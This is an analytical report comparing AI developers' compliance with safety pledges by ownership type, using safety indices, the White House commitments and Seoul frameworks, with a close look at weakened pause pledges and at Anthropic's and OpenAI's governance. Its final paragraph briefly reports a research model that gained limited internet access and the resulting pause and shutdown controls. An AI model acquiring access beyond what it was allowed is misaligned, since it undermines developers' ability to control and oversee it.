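Even China's published rules make its developers' voluntary pledges hard to assess. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The required tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. CAICT's guide to good practice includes registration, safety assessments and labels on AI-generated content, so a company can appear to exceed its obligations by doing what the law already requires.

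A pledge may also later become law. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect this to happen again have a reason to comply early, even if they care little about keeping their word.

Researchers could compare signatories with other companies on a promise that goes beyond the law, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They could also see what signatories do after officials relax a rule, as Bellon did with fracking companies. A developer holding back a model its government wanted released would be even stronger evidence. None of these tests is conclusive, because officials can give instructions privately.

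A government order can protect the public as well as a kept promise does, but the protection may not last as long. Officials can withdraw the order when their priorities change, and the protection could then end without the developer breaking its word.

### Whose disapproval counts

A state-linked developer has most reason to fear the officials who control its appointments, funding and licenses. Public anger matters mainly when it worries those officials. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested this in a nationwide experiment in China. They randomly assigned companies that violated pollution standards to receive either public or private complaints. The study covered nearly 25,000 major polluters, about a third of which were violating the standards at the start.

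Public complaints to regulators on Weibo, a social media platform, reduced pollution violations by more than 60 percent in an experiment by Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022 draft). Private complaints had a smaller effect. The researchers concluded that public complaints made regulators worry more about unrest and less about economic growth. The experiment was not limited to state-owned companies, and the pollution was already illegal. Skipped safety tests would also be harder for citizens to notice than pollution.

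Foreign campaigners have no comparable way to put pressure on Chinese or Emirati officials. They can embarrass a developer at an international summit, which may help explain why G42 published its framework just before one, but they cannot threaten the developer's funding or its managers' jobs.

Foreign governments can do much more if they control something the developer needs. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had promised, under pressure from Washington, to phase out Chinese hardware. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 would risk losing access to such chips if it alarmed American officials. The same threat would be weaker against Z.ai, because the United States already restricted Z.ai's access to American technology in January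 2025.

Foreign customers can influence a developer to the extent that they pay it. A bank that buys an AI service from G42 can demand evidence of good security and cancel its contract if it gets none. If people who download the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models for free stopped using them, the institute would lose no revenue.

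## Compliance scores of AI developers compared by owner

Researchers have scored AI developers' conduct in three large studies, and METR tracks which companies have published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. None of these sources compares types of owner, so the averages by owner below are new calculations from the published figures. Listed and unlisted companies have almost the same average, but there are so few companies that the comparison could miss even a fairly large effect of ownership.

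### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered company documents, test results and news reports up to June 3. It also sent a 35-question survey to each of the nine developers, and five answered. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

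Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An F counts as 0, a C as 2.0 and an A as 4.0.

| Developer | Score | Owner on June 3, 2026 | Country of parent or developer | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
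| Anthropic | 2.66 | Unlisted | United States | 2021 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Unlisted | United States | 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Listed | United States | 2010 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Listed | United States | 2004 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Listed | China | 2019 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Listed | China | 2009 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Unlisted | United States | 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Unlisted | China | 2023 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Unlisted | France | 2023 |

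The four listed developers average 1.27 and the five unlisted ones 1.28, but the unlisted developers' scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.10 compared with 0.54. Unlisted developers took the top two places and the bottom three, and none scored close to the group's average.

The gap between listed and unlisted developers is weak evidence of a link between ownership and compliance, because its direction depends on how one or two companies are classified. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public later in June, before the institute published the index. Counting xAI as listed would lower the listed average to 1.15 and raise the unlisted average to 1.44. If Anthropic also moved to the listed group, as its owners in December would suggest, listed developers would average 1.40 and unlisted developers 1.03. The June classification is still the right one for these grades.

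The two groups also scored similarly in each of the six domains, differing by less than half a point when the published letter grades are converted to numbers. The gap is widest for current harms, where listed developers did better. This is partly because xAI failed that domain after reviewers criticized the use of its Grok model to create sexual images of people, including minors.

Dividing the developers more finely by owner gives groups of two to four companies. The four under founder control (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) average 1.11. The three venture-backed developers average 1.76, but they include both the best and the worst scorers in the index.

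The largest gap is between the two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, which average 2.47, and the other seven developers, which average 0.93. Some of this gap is built into the index, because one governance indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A special charter can therefore raise a developer's score even if it does not affect the developer's conduct. But that indicator is only one of 37, so it cannot explain most of the 1.5-point gap.

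### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied a larger sample, the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Two researchers independently checked each company against the 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with the other researchers.

| Company | Owner at the end of 2024 | Signed | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
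|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Unlisted | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | Listed | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Listed | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | Listed | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | Listed | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | Listed | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | Listed | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | Listed | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
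| Palantir | Listed | September 2023 | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | Unlisted | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | Unlisted | September 2023 | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | Listed | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | Unlisted | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | Unlisted | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | Listed | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The ten publicly listed companies and the six unlisted ones both average exactly 16 of 30 indicators, or 53.3 percent. These figures come from the study's table of all 480 decisions, which also gives an overall average of 53.3 percent. Different versions of the study put the overall average between 52 and 54 percent.

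The exact tie is a coincidence that depends on Apple's score. Apple signed ten months after the second group and scored far below every other company. Without it, the average for listed companies rises to 58 percent.

Scores differed much more by signing date than by type of owner. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September average 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices. This is plausible because the first group included most of the leading developers of general-purpose models, while several companies in the second mainly sold business software or computer chips.

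Listed companies score slightly higher on average than unlisted ones in both groups of signatories. The averages are 71 and 67 percent among the July 2023 signatories, and 47 and 40 percent among the September signatories. The July result depends on Inflection, which scored 37 percent and is one of only three unlisted companies in that group. Without it, the unlisted average would be 82 percent, 11 points above the listed average.

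Despite their equal totals, listed and unlisted companies also differed on individual commitments. One commitment was to red-team models before release, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously. Unlisted companies met 50 percent of the red-teaming indicators and listed companies met 27 percent. Listed companies did better on the commitment to help with society's greatest challenges, meeting 47 percent of the indicators compared with 17 percent for unlisted companies. That commitment includes training programs for students and workers, which large established companies often run anyway.

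Listed and unlisted companies tied overall, but the unlisted companies led on red-teaming, which is closer to what a safety framework requires. Anthropic and OpenAI account for all of that lead. Both met every red-teaming indicator, while the other four unlisted companies met 25 percent of them, about the same as the listed companies.

The study's summary gives an average score of 17 percent for protecting model weights, with zeros for 11 companies, but its detailed table gives an average of 23 percent and ten zeros. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. Based on the table's scores, publicly listed companies average 23 percent and unlisted ones 22 percent. If Palantir's score should be zero, the average for listed companies falls to 13 percent.

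### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests, users and other topics. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The five listed companies average about 46 and the eight unlisted ones about 37. IBM accounts for the listed companies' lead, since the other four average about 34.

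Scores varied much more with a company's willingness to take part than with its ownership. The seven companies that prepared their own transparency reports averaged about 54, while the six whose reports the researchers had to compile from public documents averaged about 25. Four of the five listed companies prepared their own reports, compared with three of the eight unlisted ones. Among the companies that prepared their own reports, the unlisted ones averaged slightly higher, at about 58 compared with 52.

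Scores also varied by type of customer. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, average about 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine companies. Among these four, the two listed companies and the two unlisted ones have nearly the same average. Business customers may demand more information before they buy, whoever owns the seller. The similar averages fit the expectation that customer pressure depends less on ownership than investor pressure does.

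Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has grown without venture capital and is the clearest example of an independent private company in any of these studies. It scored 14, so the good record of independent US companies on emissions may not extend to AI. But one company cannot establish a pattern, and the index measured Midjourney's openness rather than the safety of its products.

The index may make listed companies as a group look better than they are, because several of them have no score. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers. The listed companies Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and were not scored, nor were the unlisted Cohere and 01.AI, which also declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers scored some other companies that had not submitted reports, such as Anthropic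 and xAI, because they considered those companies too important to leave out.

### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments allow the most direct test, because it is easy to check whether a signatory has published a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories on METR's list had done so. The same 12 had published theirs by March 2025, according to METR's earlier count, so none of the other eight published one in the following nine months.

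| Owner at the end of 2025 | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung |
| Unlisted | Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai |
| State-owned or state-linked | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

Six of the eight listed signatories had published a framework, compared with five of the ten unlisted ones. The other two listed companies had published something related. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung released a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other five unlisted companies had published nothing that METR counted as even a partial attempt.

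These figures weakly support the prediction, based on the evidence on net zero targets, that listed companies would be more likely to publish their plans. If ownership had no effect, listed companies would still do at least this well by chance about 28 percent of the time.

The listed companies' lead also depends on the date. Z.ai and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. If they are counted as listed, and assuming neither has published a framework since, six of ten listed companies have published one, compared with five of eight unlisted companies. Going public did not quickly lead Z.ai to publish a framework, as it still had not done so five months after its listing.

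A published framework can also be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54 percent, so even the strongest frameworks leave out much that competitors include.

### Country, age and other explanations

Country is a better predictor than ownership in two of the four sources. In the AI Safety Index, the five US developers average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64. Among the US developers, unlisted companies average 1.86 and listed ones 1.67. Outside the United States, listed companies average 0.88 and unlisted ones 0.40. Because the gap reverses outside the United States, listing itself is probably not the cause.

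The Seoul count shows the same pattern. Nine of the 11 US signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Among US companies, five of the six listed signatories and four of the five unlisted ones had published one. Listed companies therefore lead overall mostly because four of the five unlisted companies without a framework were Chinese or French.

Differences in scores between countries may reflect factors such as law, language and distance from the groups that assign the scores. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by US and European norms. Chinese companies may still lose points for reporting to officials instead of the public.

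A company's age could explain the index scores just as well as ownership could. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023 and have the three lowest scores, averaging 0.48. A new company has had less time to build a safety team, publish research or set up a way for employees to report concerns. All three were unlisted in June, so they pull down the unlisted average. Without them, the unlisted group includes only Anthropic and OpenAI, which average 2.47, nearly twice the listed average.

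That comparison does not show that unlisted owners are better. Anthropic and OpenAI are also in the same country, have the same type of charter and were founded with an emphasis on safety. The White House study cannot separate age from ownership, because every unlisted signatory was less than ten years old at the end of 2024 and every listed one was at least 20.

Wealthier companies do not always score higher. Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, the world's three most valuable companies at the end of 2024, have an average White House score of 46 percent, below the average for all 16 signatories. AI21 Labs, a much smaller company, scored 66 in the transparency index, ahead of Google and Amazon. Money helps to pay for testing, but a rich company can choose not to fund tests or not to disclose them.

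Companies with open models, whose weights anyone can download, average about 50 in the transparency index, compared with 35 for the rest. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. In the AI Safety Index, all four developers from outside the United States have low scores, but all four are also known for releasing open models, so it is unclear whether country or openness is responsible.

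Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety in advanced AI, predicts the White House scores better than anything else. Its six members, which include both listed and unlisted companies, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten signatories. Membership itself helped companies meet two of the 30 indicators, both on sharing information, but that accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap. The forum may encourage good practice, or companies already investing in safety may have been more likely to join.

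### What such small samples can rule out

Nine companies are too few to rule out an effect of ownership. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between listed and unlisted developers in the AI Safety Index extends about 1.4 points in favor of either group, and a 1.4-point difference is as large as the gap between OpenAI and Z.ai. For the White House scores, the interval extends about 24 percentage points in each direction, which is the gap between the July and September signatories.

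These intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the companies as random draws from a larger population, which they are not. Still, they show that the data are far from settling the question. With scores as varied as those in the index, a study would need about 50 companies of each type to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point, and there are fewer than 100 frontier AI developers in the world.

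With so few companies, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits the ranking. The two public benefit corporations took the top two places in the index, which would happen by chance once in 36 tries. The three companies founded in 2023 took the bottom three places, a one in 84 chance. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, a one in 126 chance. Each pattern would look convincing if someone had predicted it, but anyone who checks enough characteristics after seeing the ranking will find some that match.

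Three sets of scores show little difference by owner, but combining the studies adds less evidence than three independent results would. All four sources cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the researchers relied on many of the same company documents.

Comparing a company's grades before and after a change of owner avoids some of these problems, since its country and founding date stay the same. Z.ai's grade in the index fell from D in December 2025 to D- in July 2026, and the company went public between those dates. xAI's grade fell from D to F after SpaceX bought it. But DeepSeek's grade also fell from D to F without a comparable change of owner, so the declines may reflect stricter grading or rising expectations of the whole industry.

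A developer does not need a stock-market listing to score relatively well, since Anthropic and OpenAI led the index without one. Listed companies can also score poorly, as Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 and Apple's 13 percent show. Scores vary much more among companies with the same type of owner than the averages vary between types, so an outsider can infer very little about a developer's likely score from whether it is listed.

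### What the scores measure

Companies earn higher marks in all three sets of scores for disclosing information. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and acknowledges in its full report that it had to assume companies' statements were truthful. It also gave companies credit on one indicator for answering its own survey. If listed companies are better at producing documents, as the climate evidence suggests, they should score higher even if their conduct is no safer. This makes it slightly more surprising that they did not score higher than unlisted ones, though unlisted companies that want to raise money or hire researchers also have reasons to look responsible.

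The scores also measure practices other than keeping pledges. Only about seven of the index's 37 indicators directly concern safety frameworks or voluntary codes. Others cover military contracts, the privacy of user data and whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could keep every pledge and still lose points for selling to a military or declining to sign that statement.

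The institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks despite having none, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

The White House scores include points that companies earned without effort. Companies that made no audio or visual models received full credit for marking such content as AI-generated. All 16 signatories received credit for joining a government consortium on AI safety. These points narrow the differences between companies and therefore between types of owner.

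The transparency index is even less suited to measuring compliance with safety pledges. It covers matters such as how much water a company used to train its model and how it organizes its staff. These may matter to the public, but a company that disclosed all of them could still release a dangerous model.

None of the four sources measures whether developers keep their commitments when doing so requires a sacrifice. The top four developers in the AI Safety Index are the same four that had weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

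## What happened to pledges when they became costly or owners changed

By mid-2026, four developers had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Two were unlisted (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two belonged to listed companies (Google DeepMind and Meta). Their revisions, and the changes of owner at Anthropic, xAI and Z.ai, are the closest thing the AI industry has to a test of whether ownership matters when a pledge becomes costly.

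### How the four pause pledges changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe that AI might help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

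In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, though it still expected to delay a model if the company led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

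OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

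Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model below the danger threshold. In February 2025 it added that its use of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because safeguards do society much less good if only one company has them.

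In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk and not to release any that posed a "high" risk. It judged risk by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise depended partly on competitors from the start, because a model no longer meets that definition once other models can enable the same catastrophe.

| Developer | Owner when the pledge changed | Earlier promise | Later position |
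|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | Hold back models that outrun safeguards, or take other steps (2024) | May depend on what other developers adopt (2025) |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control, outside investors | No release above "medium" risk, no development above "high" (2023) | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system (2025) |
| Anthropic | Venture-backed | Pause training if safety measures fall behind (2023) | No promise to pause alone (2026) |
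| Meta | Listed | Stop development at "critical" risk (2025) | Weakened or voided, according to the index's reviewers (2026) |

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that assesses risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Readers may therefore want to discount the reviewers' tone, but they can check the changes in wording themselves.

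All four companies retreated, so their type of owner can't explain a difference between them. The order of events doesn't point to ownership either. Anthropic, then unlisted, was the first to add an exception tied to rivals' conduct. Google DeepMind, which has a listed parent, followed four months later, and the unlisted OpenAI two months after that. Competition is a more likely cause, since it affected all four, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all referred to it. But none of the four had a board that ordinary shareholders could replace, so the comparison doesn't show what a developer under ordinary shareholder control would have done.

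In the same month that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it kept its commitment to limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Because of those limits, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and gave up the contract. The owners were the same in both cases, but the consequences for the company differed. Anthropic lost one customer and won public sympathy by refusing the Pentagon, while it could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing.

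### Promises that depend on competitors

There are reasonable arguments for a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a promise depend on what rival developers do. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents little harm and may lose customers to a less careful developer. A company is also more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to fall behind its competitors.

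But such clauses let one careless developer release all the others. Suppose four developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a pause pledge. If the pledges are unconditional, an average of 3.6 developers will keep them. If each pledge lapses when any other developer breaks its own, the chance that all four keep their pledges is 66 percent, and the average falls to 2.6. With nine developers, the chance that all of them keep their pledges falls to 39 percent.

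The real clauses are less mechanical, since they permit a company to relax its safeguards but don't require it to. But several of the nine leading developers have published no framework, so the condition for relaxing may be easy to meet. Such clauses also make a company's ownership structure less important. For example, even if Alphabet's shareholders are watching closely, whether Google DeepMind is free to release a model could depend on what DeepSeek does.

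*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the company's independent trust must both approve the report. This makes it harder for managers to use that argument quietly.

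Several companies have moved from promising to pause alone to supporting a pause by everyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these calls would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry.

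### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

When Anthropic went public, its founders gained votes they had not had before, and outside investors lost some of theirs. This formal shift was the opposite of what critics had expected, which was that public shareholders would gain power over the company's safety decisions.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits its directors to put safety ahead of profit but gives the public no way to make them do so. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and use a special share to choose directors. The company wanted them to make sure that its leaders had reason to test for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else, but did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. The trust's power grew in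 stages, starting with one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

News reports disagree about how many of the seven directors the trust now controls. NPR reported that it appoints four. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reported that the trust elects three and only nominates a fourth. It can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

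The charter that Anthropic filed with its prospectus supports the Associated Press's account over NPR's simplified count. As Sharma notes, the charter lets the trust elect a majority of the board but sets additional approval requirements for one seat. Anthropic wrote on the prospectus's cover that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" this majority, and "generally" leaves room for those requirements.

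The exception matters because the other six directors could split evenly over delaying a model. The seventh director, proposed by the trust and accepted by the founders' committee, would then cast the deciding vote. The trust could not replace that director during the dispute unless the committee agreed. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

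Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of those votes through a single share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, when investors with preferred shares still elected one director and one of the trust's four seats was vacant.

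| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust chooses | Four of seven | Three of seven, plus a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Other directors | Two elected by common shareholders, one by preferred investors | Three elected by shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes |
| Who can end the trust | A large enough supermajority of shareholders | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |
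| When investors can sell | In private deals | On any trading day |

The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, according to Lichtenberg, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote. Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so investors will need longer to replace directors. The trust's share has no expiration date, so the trust may become more powerful as the founders leave.

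At the end of October, only four of the five trustee seats were filled, by the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, was an AI safety researcher. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

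### Dissolving the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described the shareholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent as a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The law professor Jesse Fried considered it the best part of the design. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he argued that trustees who knew investors could remove them would avoid pushing too far (described in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

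That argument applied to the rules before the listing. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders, so any one founder can block it and outside investors can no longer do it alone. Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who imagined a board fight over extra tests, worries that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and take away the trust's control. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

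The founders and employees would have a great deal of money at stake. Each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion at the listing, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion. Even if that estimate includes the founders' shares, the other employees own more than $10 million each on average. If a delay cut the share price by 5 percent, each founder's stake would lose at least $1 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing. Because the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, about $200 million of that loss would be personal and the rest would reduce their giving.

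The trust also has little influence over a single release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), reports from the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with a decision would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. A model could be on sale before they finished removing directors.

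The board may not decide either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to let the directors decide whether to release a dangerous model. A board committee on safety and risk does oversee such matters. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had put both on the board.

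Public shareholders who think the trustees are neglecting their duty will find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue only after holding at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Those shares would be worth roughly $100 billion at the company's first-day value, and nobody who bought at the listing could qualify before November 2027.

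### Whether listing will change Anthropic's conduct

Gadinis expects the listing to make Anthropic more open. Investors will ask many questions, and the company will answer partly because securities law requires it to and partly to win their trust. He thinks this could affect Anthropic's conduct as much as the other mechanisms in its structure.

On November 2, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. Under the company's policy, outsiders might have learned that it was close to this point anyway, but probably not so soon or in a document that carries legal liability.

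The same filing shows why investors might object to a delay. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, mostly for computing power. That averages about $3.7 billion a month, which the company would owe whether or not its newest model was on sale. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice and had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

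Those bills would not force Anthropic to release a model early. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, enough to cover payments of that size for almost three years even if revenue stopped. The listing raised more. Amodei made a similar argument on the first day of trading, saying the company's stronger finances would strengthen its resolve. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said.

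Tallarita doubts that cash reserves remove the pressure from investors. If Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, he told NPR, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to push back. They can't outvote the founders, so the pressure would have to come from a lower share price, which would reduce the wealth of people inside the company or make it harder to pay new staff in shares.

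Some staff and former allies think Anthropic has already changed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit in September over safety concerns. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its aim of putting safety and humans at the center. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge seven months before Coxon resigned, and he resigned two months before the listing, so being a listed company caused neither, though preparing to list might have contributed.

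### OpenAI's foundation and its 2026 pause

OpenAI, by comparison, is not publicly traded. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 percent of the shares but, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

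On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It chooses the whole board, and its committee can intervene in a particular release without replacing anyone. But management still makes the first decision. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough.

The committee's independence is also uncertain. Most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

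OpenAI's nonprofit board used a similar power on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors objected. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a disagreement about safety, but Gioino cites reports that safety was part of it. Either way, the directors had full legal control but could not uphold their decision once staff and investors opposed it, and the same could happen to Anthropic's trustees.

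Fried and Reiter found only one other company that had given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of its Israeli partner. Some American states sold Unilever shares in response, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the outcome the board had tried to prevent. Fried concludes that guardians can damage the cause they were appointed to protect if they go further than the owner will tolerate, though three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

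Fried also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if investors disliked it. The question has not come up yet because Altman postponed the company's listing.

OpenAI has, however, stopped work at its own expense. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, the company had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method of training models with rewards.

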